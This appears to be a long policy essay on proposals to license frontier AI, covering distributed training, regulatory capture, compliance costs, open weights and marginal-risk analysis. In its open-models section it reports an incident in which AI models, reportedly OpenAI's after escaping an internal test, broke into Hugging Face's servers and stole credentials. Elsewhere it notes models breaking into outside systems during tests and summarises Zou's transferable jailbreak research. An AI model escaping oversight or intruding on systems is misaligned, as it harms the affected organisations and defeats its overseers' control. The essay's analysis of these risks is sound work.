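Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought that limits on training would fail even against people without a data centre. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay mainly about the concentration of power, Howard (2023) claimed that people around the world could now train a model together on their own computers. Gamers already owned suitable GPUs, which by his account had more total capacity than the chips then in use for AI. They could install a small program and donate their spare computing, as volunteers had done for SETI@home, which searched for alien signals, and Folding@home, which simulated proteins. He argued that to stop them, a government would have to put surveillance into every chip and monitor people's home computers.

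The main obstacle is communication between chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each do part of the work and exchange results after every step, over very fast connections inside a data centre. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil said that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

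Researchers have reduced the amount of communication considerably. With a method called DiLoCo, groups of chips work independently for many steps before combining their results. *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes a 2024 test by the startup Prime Intellect, in which four groups exchanged results only once every 125 steps. The groups trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to the same quality as a single cluster would have, but used 20% more computing. The company then trained a 10-billion-parameter model across several sites. In April 2025 it began INTELLECT-2, a distributed run to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that if such models proved valuable, loose federations of organisations might become a new kind of AI developer.

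Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Howard was right that people can train a useful model this way, but wrong to conclude in 2023 that compute limits were already impossible to enforce. Volunteers could not get near the scale at which most of the proposed limits would apply.

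A more realistic way to evade the rules would be to spread a training run over several small data centres, each below the size that has to report. Erdil thought this might be possible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large companies such as Google and OpenAI already train across several sites. They do it to get more computing power, though, and everyone knows who they are. A regulator looking for a hidden run would have to combine reports from many small sites, which is the widening surveillance that Kapoor and Narayanan predicted.

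### Rules that miss their target

A regulator must decide who deserves a licence as well as find unlicensed developers. Eleven scholars, most of them at Stanford, doubted that the US government was ready to make those decisions. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) used the title phrase for rules that fail to reduce the harm they target, or that reduce it at the expense of another goal. For example, licensing language models for fear that they would help people build biological weapons would not restrict laboratories that make dangerous material to order. The scholars thought tighter rules for those laboratories might work better. As an example of the second kind of failure, an agency that collects little personal data to protect privacy may be unable to check whether a system discriminates by race.

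The full study, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), described the practical difficulties of licensing. Car regulators can design crash tests because they know how people drive, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it, so it is hard to decide which tests it should have to pass. Developers also update their models constantly, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. It would need experts to do this work, but fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs take government jobs. Developers could also avoid a compute threshold by training several models just below it and combining their outputs.

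Guha and colleagues did not think the milder tools were easy either. A disclosure rule might require developers to publish information that nobody knows how to collect, and officials would need the expertise to check it. Registration at least gives regulators a list of models to match with accident reports. But if registering burdens academics and open-source groups, the government could know less as a result, because much of the public knowledge about large models comes from their work.

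The reliability of an audit depends on who controls the auditor. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil-rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, the company seems to have severely limited what the audit covered, and it required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. Even in financial accounting, where a professional regulator oversees auditors, inspectors expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed for 2022.

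They still wanted the government to act. They recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, perhaps with light registration, and government oversight of independent auditors. They preferred to give existing agencies more authority rather than create a new one. Open developers could accept most of this, though an audit can be expensive for a small group.

### What AI regulators could borrow from drug approval

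Supporters of licensing often pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined how well this system would suit frontier models. Under what they call approval regulation, a company has to run a minimum set of experiments, and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results.

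They concluded that simply copying drug regulation would work badly for AI in four areas. The product is harder to define because a model, unlike a pill with a fixed formula, changes with every update. Regulators also face Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put sensible probabilities on the possible harms. The risks may spread beyond the person who uses the product. And many parties share the work of building, adapting and selling an AI system.

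The last difficulty is especially serious for open models, because the people who fine-tune a downloaded model may have no contact with its developer. The FDA can partly address the problem of updates to medical devices that use AI by approving a plan for limited future changes along with the device. That could work for a company's own updates, but a developer cannot write such a plan for the changes other people will make to its weights.

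Slow review is another problem. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. The median for drug applications had been 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992, and researchers suspect that the agency saved time partly by accepting weaker evidence. Even in ten months, an AI developer may replace the model under review.

Drug approval makes companies produce evidence, a feature that seems well worth copying. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that cannot sell without approval also has a strong motive to comply, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as a business expense. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic about approval regulation for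 frontier AI, and points to its success at the FDA and in aviation. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the difficulties they had found. They objected to copying the system before regulators had learned how to test the product.

### Whether partial enforcement is worth having

Regulators do have one big advantage, because frontier training needs chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Large shipments of hardware are much easier to track than files. Guha and colleagues note that governments focused export controls on hardware for this reason, but that companies can redesign products to avoid the rules, as Nvidia did with a slower chip for China.

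Even a rule that some people break can be useful. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, once had to deal with an unlicensed radio station run from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he predicted that people would use free models to get around a licensing system, which he called "pirate AI". Instead of licences, he wanted a new agency and enforceable standards for everyone who offers AI. But radio licences are still useful despite pirate stations, because those stations are weaker than licensed ones and the commission finds and closes them. The comparison understates how hard AI licences would be to enforce, since a radio station can be detected from its broadcasts and a model on a private computer sends out no such signal.

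Kapoor and Narayanan's two main claims were that nobody could enforce licensing and that it would leave advanced AI to a handful of companies. One objection is that these claims conflict, because an unenforceable rule could hardly keep others out.

Licensing could drive out honest competitors while doing little about the people it was meant to stop. A university or a startup would obey a licensing law because it has a known address and money that a court can take, while a criminal group or a hostile intelligence service would ignore it. The damage to competition could also start at once, while enforcement might fail only years later, when training had become cheap.

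But separating the two groups also reveals a gap in Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Very few criminals could train a frontier model themselves, so they would have to steal one, pay for access or wait for a law-abiding developer to publish its weights. If a licence stopped Meta from releasing a dangerous model, it would also keep that model from criminals who would never apply for a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan showed why regulators would struggle to stop determined people from training models, but in the short term licensing could work mainly by restricting what law-abiding developers release.

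Law-abiding developers in other countries are a much harder problem for enforcement. TII broke no American law by publishing Falcon. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. By late 2026 the best Chinese open models trailed the leading closed ones by a matter of months.

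A delay can be valuable if people use it to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on laboratories. But how long a delay American licensing could cause depends on how far the best foreign publisher of models is behind American developers. Judging by the record since 2025, "a few years" looks like too high an estimate, unless China adopted similar rules. American licensing might also have slowed Chinese developers indirectly, since some of them learned from published American models, but it is hard to say by how much.

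## The claim that licensing would entrench the largest companies

Kapoor and Narayanan listed the harms they expected if licensing left advanced AI to a handful of companies, and Howard repeated the list. It included security flaws shared by many products and those companies deciding what speech is acceptable.

Critics expected licensing to concentrate the industry because compliance would take a larger share of a small firm's budget than a large one's, and because large firms would influence the officials who grant licences. They also expected people who held a model's full weights to have more power than people who could use it only through a restricted service. These problems need different remedies, and some exist even without licensing.

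### What compliance costs a small firm

Much of the work of getting a licence is the same whatever the applicant's size. Suppose the tests, paperwork and legal advice for one licence cost $5 million. A startup that spends $50 million a year would use a tenth of its budget on the licence, while a company that spends $10 billion would use 0.05%. If the startup had 100,000 customers and the large company had 100 million, the licence would cost the startup $50 per customer and the large company 5 cents.

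Waiting for a license could cost the startup more than the paperwork. If a decision took ten months, about as long as the FDA's median review of a standard drug application, the startup would spend roughly $42 million while it waited. Some of that money would still pay for useful work, but a large company could bear the delay more easily because it has other products to sell.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what developers would pay to comply with the European Parliament's proposed rules for foundation models. These rules required testing, documentation and a quality management system, but no licence. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, assumed each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, plus outside evaluators.

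| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible, and they probably were for the companies it counted. But its estimate also supports the critics' point about size, because the share is about 19 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

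The gap would be wider for a group with little money, because the estimate includes €41 million in staff costs for every model, based on half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022, and assumes that developers buy their own chips. Training Falcon-40B would have cost roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million at rental prices. If compliance had cost the same €0.8 million (about $0.9 million), it would have added at least two-fifths to that cost and might have doubled it. The Future Society recommended its stricter duties for models trained with 10^24 operations, about four times what Falcon used, so a rule with that threshold would not have covered Falcon.

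California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It places duties on every frontier developer, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, but no developer appears to have published what it spends on complying.

Official forecasts may not help much. For one analysis, AEI, a free-market think tank, asked chatbots to estimate the work needed to comply with a different California rule, on risk assessments. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year, compared with the official figure of 120. Chatbot estimates are not measurements either, but even 580 hours is only about a third of one person's working year.

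A high threshold would solve much of the cost problem. The Future Society found six companies that had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations by late 2023, and none that had reached 10^26. A licence required only at 10^26 would have cost startups nothing that year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills on frontier AI often combine a high compute threshold with a second threshold based on computing costs or revenue, which exempts small firms more directly.

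But an exemption of this kind protects a small firm only while its models lag behind the best ones. As Howard pointed out, a newcomer would need permission to develop a model as good as the best existing ones, which is when it would start to threaten the leaders. Startups below the threshold could also lose the free models they build on if the companies above it could no longer publish weights. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, which would help with the paperwork but not with either of these problems.

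### Influence over the regulator

Regulators need experts to decide what a safe model is, and most of the experts work for the companies that would be regulated. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, warned in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'* that companies could end up choosing what they are accountable for and how the government assesses it. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz told a Senate forum that letting a few large corporations dictate the future of AI was among the most dangerous risks for Americans. Howard thought a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology.

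Anderljung and colleagues had listed standard precautions against regulatory capture: a regulator can consult many different groups, use independent experts, rotate its staff and make former officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. These measures cost little compared with training a frontier model, but they do not increase the number of experts who have never worked for a large developer.

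The industry can also shape rules without sitting on any board. For instance, whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which activities count towards the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that the only earlier public guidelines on this came from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by major technology companies. This is hardly proof of capture, since someone had to write the first guidelines, but it shows that these companies had the staff to write them.

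Any regulator risks being captured by the industry it regulates, including the agencies that Howard would have trusted to oversee AI in medicine. Capture could do more harm under licensing than under a reporting requirement, because a licensing board could keep a competitor out of the market, while an office that only collects reports could at worst lose them or demand too many.

The same worry returned in 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed outside testing or certification of frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, whose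 voluntary reviews could later become compulsory. His proposal looks the most exposed to capture, because the companies would pay the people who judge their models.

Axios noted that all three companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, and that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. But these contacts did not stop the US government from twice restricting or delaying access to frontier models that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

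### Howard's argument about full weights

Howard's essay, published on 10 July 2023, is the fullest statement of the argument about power. It began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung, who were both connected with the paper, gave him drafts of it before its release.

Howard argues that a foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will not misuse it. If the government demands a guarantee anyway, developers have to keep the weights private and offer only a narrow service, such as a chat window. Outsiders can then do only what the service allows. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.

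Howard expected that if AI became powerful enough, anyone who cared about money or power would need full access to it. Organisations with about $100 million could train their own model. Others would use bribery, blackmail or theft to get the weights of an existing model, which are easy to copy. Power would therefore go to the rich and the unscrupulous, and he thought history showed that such large differences in power lead to violence and subservience.

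Howard's argument depended on how powerful AI became. If AI turned out to be merely a significant technology, he wrote, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, which would be a shame but tolerable. Like the supporters of licensing, he was worried about a future in which AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history.

However, a company that keeps its weights private has this advantage with or without a licensing law. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights by choice. Licensing would increase the advantage only if it stopped someone else from publishing a comparable model. Howard's account of theft also weakens his conclusion, since his winners include everyone who downloads stolen weights from hackers' websites or copies them, which could be many people.

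Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also fears concentrated power, but he argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that the few organisations able to afford to train the most advanced systems would have immense power even if model weights were public. Other critics held that a company can increase its power by giving models away. Bengio would make developers share control with outside groups and disclose what their models can do. Trusted researchers could examine the code without being able to take a copy.

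Bengio also asked who should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish, "CEOs of companies or democratically chosen governments?" This is a good reply to Howard's complaint that a licensing board would be undemocratic, because without licensing, whoever runs the company decides. But Bengio's plan requires governments that can control the companies, and Howard feared that the companies would become more powerful than any state. They disagree more about whether public institutions could contain concentrated power than about how dangerous it is.

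### Whether Howard read the paper fairly

Howard wrote that *Frontier AI Regulation* failed to address the gap between people with full access and everyone else, though he added in a footnote that he had not seen anyone else mention the problem. The dispute over his reading resurfaced in the comments on Ngo's *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). One commenter cited Howard as an open-source supporter whom AI safety researchers had needlessly alienated. A co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation* replied that Howard found it abhorrent to require approval for frontier models, and that no polite wording would have changed his mind.

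The co-author objected to Howard's claim that only bombing data centres and monitoring every computer could enforce the paper's proposals. He said several of the authors had worried about concentrated power for years, and that his own first major publication in the field was about it. At a seminar in July 2023, they had asked Howard whether he would still publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than the right to vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb, which the co-author thought avoided the question.

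The commenter thought one mention of the problem, on page 31, was too little for someone who considered concentration the main issue. After listening to the seminar again, he found Howard more convincing than he had in 2023. The co-author agreed that the paper should have said more about centralisation.

Howard was unfair in one respect, because the paper does say that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that those who design it should actively combat this. But that passage concerns the market position of large companies, and Howard's main objection was about who gets to use the full model. His criticism on that point is sound, and the co-author's concession supports it.

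### Regulating uses instead of models

Howard supported other forms of AI regulation. He proposed holding people liable for harm they do with AI and placing strict rules on high-risk uses such as medicine. Anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, pass safety checks first. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he thought a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers. Developers could also publish how they built their models and datasets, much as food companies print nutrition labels.

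Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, drew a similar line between a technology and its applications. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run a dangerous medical device or equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, and he thought they should treat AI the same way. In Ng (2023), *Keep Open Source Free!*, he credited the distinction to both himself and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

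Ng wanted tiered disclosure requirements based on an application's reach, so that a company with 100 million users would have to reveal more than a research project with 100. He opposed requiring licenses for AI models or burdensome reporting about them, because he thought both would shut out newcomers.

Reach is a sensible measure for disinformation, which does more damage when more people see it, but a poor one for weapons, where one capable user is enough. The motor comparison also has a weakness, because a motor has to go into another product before it can do much, while a language model needs little more than a text box. Rules for a chat application would therefore have to deal mostly with what the model inside it can do.

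Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. If running a test counts as a use, as Howard could reply, then a developer can cause harm before it has any customers, and rules for medicine or banking would not cover that harm.

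### Whether talk of extinction served the incumbents

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and many researchers signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied that the industry leaders who signed had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". It added that leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once.

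By October, critics were making the charge more bluntly. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that the largest technology companies were using the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict regulation, Business Insider reported. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". In Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he called the lobbying an attempt at regulatory capture that could leave a small number of companies in control of AI.

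Both men qualified this within days. LeCun told his followers that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, VentureBeat reported. In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng accepted that many people who feared extinction were sincere, but maintained that some lobbyists for large companies were using the fear to win licensing rules that would hold back open source.

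Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, replied in a post quoted by Business Insider that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. This is good evidence of his sincerity, but it does not address who would benefit from a licence. Bengio had answered a similar accusation in June in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He pointed out that more than 100 professors had signed the May statement, and most of them had no AI company to protect. He also agreed that new policies must not add to an already unfair concentration of power.

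The charge fits OpenAI and Microsoft better than it fits the whole industry. Meta and IBM were also very large companies, and neither campaigned for licensing. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (The Star, 2023) described technology leaders lobbying hard for rules that suited them while disagreeing about what those rules should be. Bengio wrote in 2024 that opponents of regulation often had a financial interest, and that the technology lobby had weakened or blocked laws in many countries.

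A company's motive is a good reason to check its proposed threshold and tests carefully, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Ng addressed that question directly with an illustrative calculation. He multiplied a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system goes rogue, a 1 in 100 chance that other systems fail to stop it and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means to kill everyone, and got 1 in 10 million over a century. Bengio cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction, which is 500,000 times Ng's figure. Ng's figure covers only one scenario and he called his assumptions debatable, but a gap that large mostly shows that neither side had a reliable way to estimate the risk.

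### Concentration without licensing

The United States never adopted the licensing that Altman proposed, so the years since 2023 give some idea of how the market developed without it. In July 2026, the three executives whom LeCun had accused in 2023 were still the ones "racing hardest to build superhuman AI," as Axios put it. This is a crude measure of concentration because it ignores how users, revenue and computing power are divided among companies, but it suggests that a small group can stay ahead without help from licensing.

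Licensing would have added another barrier for newcomers, but avoiding it would not have been enough to make the frontier competitive. Training is expensive, and Howard had identified other reasons. Google, for example, has more data than its rivals, designs its own chips and learns from the people who use its products.

The critics' strongest evidence is a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Axios reported that it had reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026 with weights anyone could download. If publishing such a model is legal, a startup can use it without asking OpenAI or Google for access, and the gap between full weights and a restricted service matters much less. An American licence would not have stopped a Chinese company from training the model, though Congress could have restricted its use in the United States. Kimi K3 therefore supports the claim that open weights spread power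 more strongly than the claim that licensing would have prevented American competition.

Support for open models no longer divides the companies as it did in 2023. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open weights. Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and methods that help China build such models, but did not call for a complete ban. Ng has since renewed his accusation, telling R&D World that prominent laboratories spread fear to get laws passed against open-weight models. Because OpenAI signed Huang's letter, that accusation is even harder to apply to the companies as a group than it was in 2023.

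## The claim that open models are safer

Kapoor and Narayanan's list of harms included security flaws shared by many products. Other critics of licensing agreed that secrecy would make AI less secure. Zuckerberg told the Senate forum that open-source software is more secure because more people inspect it. Some critics wanted defenders to be able to run and adapt a model privately, and others wanted a variety of models so that a single flaw could not affect everyone.

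These arguments concern different kinds of safety. Inspection may help people make a model less biased or more reliable, but that does not make it harder for criminals to use. Supporters of licensing worried mostly about criminal use.

### What outsiders can learn from an open model

The best evidence for inspection comes from groups that published much more than weights. In 2023 Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They trained the models on public data in a known order and saved 154 copies of each during training, so anyone can check what a model had read by a certain point and what it had learned from it.

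Biderman's team used Pythia for an experiment that nobody could run through an API. They studied memorisation, in which a model repeats passages of its training data word for word. This is a privacy problem if the passages contain personal information. They found that a passage's position in the training data made little difference to whether the model memorised it, so a developer cannot protect sensitive text just by reordering the data.

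Researchers have also audited the image data of LAION, a German non-profit that released lists of billions of links to captioned images. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on some of these images. Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared a LAION dataset of 400 million images with one of 2 billion, and found that hateful content was nearly 12% more common in the larger one. In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford reported that a third LAION dataset linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took it offline. Outsiders could not have audited OpenAI's image data this way, because the company kept it private. But LAION could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

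*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) accepted that much of this work requires more than the weights. The paper's 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla's AI company and EleutherAI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits of openness. They pointed out that researchers need the training data to trace the source of a bias or to check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Meta did not publish the training data for Llama 2. The argument from inspection therefore supports releases like EleutherAI's better than those like Meta's.

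Open weights help with some research that closed products obstruct. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated online behavior, including abuse, which most closed models would have refused to write.

### Running a model on one's own machines

A hospital or bank may not be allowed to send its records to another company. It can instead run an open model on its own computers and fine-tune it on private data. In 2023 Tianyu Han and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to answer medical questions, partly so that hospitals could use such a model without sharing patients' information.

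Security teams have a similar problem. In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face's servers and, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with leading models through commercial APIs. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

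The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was behind the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI models had carried it out after escaping from an internal test, and that OpenAI took several days to notice. He also wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open model. But by Hugging Face's own account, its existing monitoring system, which uses a language model that the company did not name, raised the alarm, and the company used GLM-5.2 only afterwards, to investigate.

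Even so, the incident is good evidence for the campaign's argument about defenders. A closed provider could fix part of the problem by giving approved security teams a version with fewer restrictions, but those teams would still have to send stolen passwords to the provider during an attack. The incident also weakens the assumption that a developer controls a model as long as it keeps the weights private.

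Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, claimed little more than this. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model ready that they could run themselves. Nvidia, which sells the chips for running such models, went further and cited the incident when it announced an alliance of dozens of companies to build open AI tools for cyber defence.

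### Whether many models fail separately

If thousands of products depend on one model, an attack that works on the model may work on all of them. Kapoor and colleagues call this a monoculture and compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used processors that exposed a huge number of computers in 2018. They expect open models to reduce the danger because people can customise them, so that products built on them behave differently from one another.

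Research with open weights has produced evidence against this claim. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find text that makes a model obey requests it should refuse. The same text worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Models from different companies can evidently share a weakness, so having more of them does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

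Customising a model may not remove its weaknesses. Vicuna, for example, was a fine-tuned LLaMA, so it could inherit LLaMA's flaws along with its abilities. A thousand versions of LLaMA are less varied than a thousand models trained separately. Open release probably still helps somewhat, because a customer who can download several models is less exposed to one company's outage or bad decision.

Defenders of open models can cite Zou's study as a case in which open weights allowed academics to find a flaw in closed products and warn the makers, though opponents can reply that open weights would have helped a criminal find it too.

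### Why weights are unlike source code

Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software works best for a flaw that sits in one place. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. One line of its code copied data into memory without checking that there was enough room, which could let an attacker take over the device. A programmer who reads that line can see the mistake and add the missing check. (When Kapoor and colleagues showed the code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, both models found the problem.)

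Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues needed a whole research paper to explain how the smallest version of GPT-2 arrives at "Mary" when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". That model has 124 million parameters, and the largest Llama 2 has more than 500 times as many. Researchers need the weights for this kind of work, but a model can be downloaded thousands of times without anyone understanding it.

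*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case against the comparison with open-source software. It used a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe for judging whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each can use it, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

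The safety case for openness is stronger for software than for AI. Attackers can often find a software flaw without seeing the code, and programmers can usually repair it completely and send out the fix automatically. The case is weaker for AI particularly because flaws are harder to repair and fixes are harder to distribute. Developers often cannot tell what inside a model causes a bad behaviour, and retraining may only make it rarer. After an open release, they also cannot make people use the corrected version.

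Seger and colleagues admit that software users often fail to install updates too, because they do not know about them or because the new version does not work with their other programs. But a software update usually protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before. Criminals and people who make nude art with an image generator therefore both have a reason to keep the old version. People can also cheaply remove the safeguards from released weights.

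Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that openness would increasingly favour attackers, and Seger and colleagues also treated that conclusion as tentative. Whether openness favours attackers could vary by model and use. Still, they seem right that the security record of open-source software is little evidence of whether a particular model is safe to publish.

### The case for holding some models back

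Seger and colleagues wrote that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They worried that the next generation might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they thought some of those models should not be open to all, "at least not initially".

They argued partly from how cheap a finished model is to run. They estimated that Meta had spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker might need only a few good answers, for example to find one serious flaw in a power grid's software.

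They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. A company can release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and found no evidence of misuse in that time. A company can also let approved researchers fine-tune the model through a special API, or pay members of the public who report safety problems.

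These alternatives have weaknesses, some of which Seger and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI got more than 1,500 entries when it offered prizes for reports about ChatGPT, but few contained anything new. A developer that picks its own auditors can pick friendly ones, so Seger and colleagues wanted governments to consider making audits compulsory for dangerous models. Sending the weights only to approved researchers is also risky, since that is how Meta lost control of LLaMA. An auditor with limited access may miss problems that appear only after fine-tuning.

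### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues thought both sides were arguing with too little evidence. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools. Zuckerberg's reply about anthrax at the Senate forum was an informal version of this argument. The US Commerce Department adopted the idea in its 2024 review of open models.

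Their framework has six steps, adapted from the way security specialists analyse threats. They applied it to hackers who use AI to find flaws in software:

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might cause the harm, how, and with what resources | Individuals, small groups or states search for flaws they can exploit |
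| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools, and one flaw may be enough for them |
| Existing defences | How people protect themselves now | Several layers of security, scans of their own code, and payments to people who report flaws |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of attackers succeeding with one; closed providers struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
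| Ease of defence | Whether better defences can offset the new risk | Defenders can use the same models to scan code and watch for attacks |
| Uncertainty | What has to stay true for the answer to hold | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open models made it far easier for someone with no skill. The models ran on ordinary laptops, and users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. There were already documented victims. This part of the paper supports the senators' complaint to Meta more than Zuckerberg's reply.

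They then used the framework to grade seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Seger and colleagues' discussion of malware, for instance, did not show how common such attacks already were or compare open models with the internet or closed models. Another study estimated how much AI would reduce the cost of writing propaganda, but left out the cost of distributing it, which may be much larger. The one complete study, by Thiel and two colleagues, was about computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They measured how common the images were (less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined), traced most of them to versions of Stable Diffusion, and looked at how well possible defences would work.

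Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study could still be right, but it did not prove that open models had increased the risk. The remaining dispute is over who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues wanted good evidence of harm before governments put heavy burdens on open developers. Seger and colleagues wanted a rigorous risk assessment before a developer published a highly capable model, because nobody can undo the release if the evidence arrives later. The case for caution is stronger when the possible harm is more severe.

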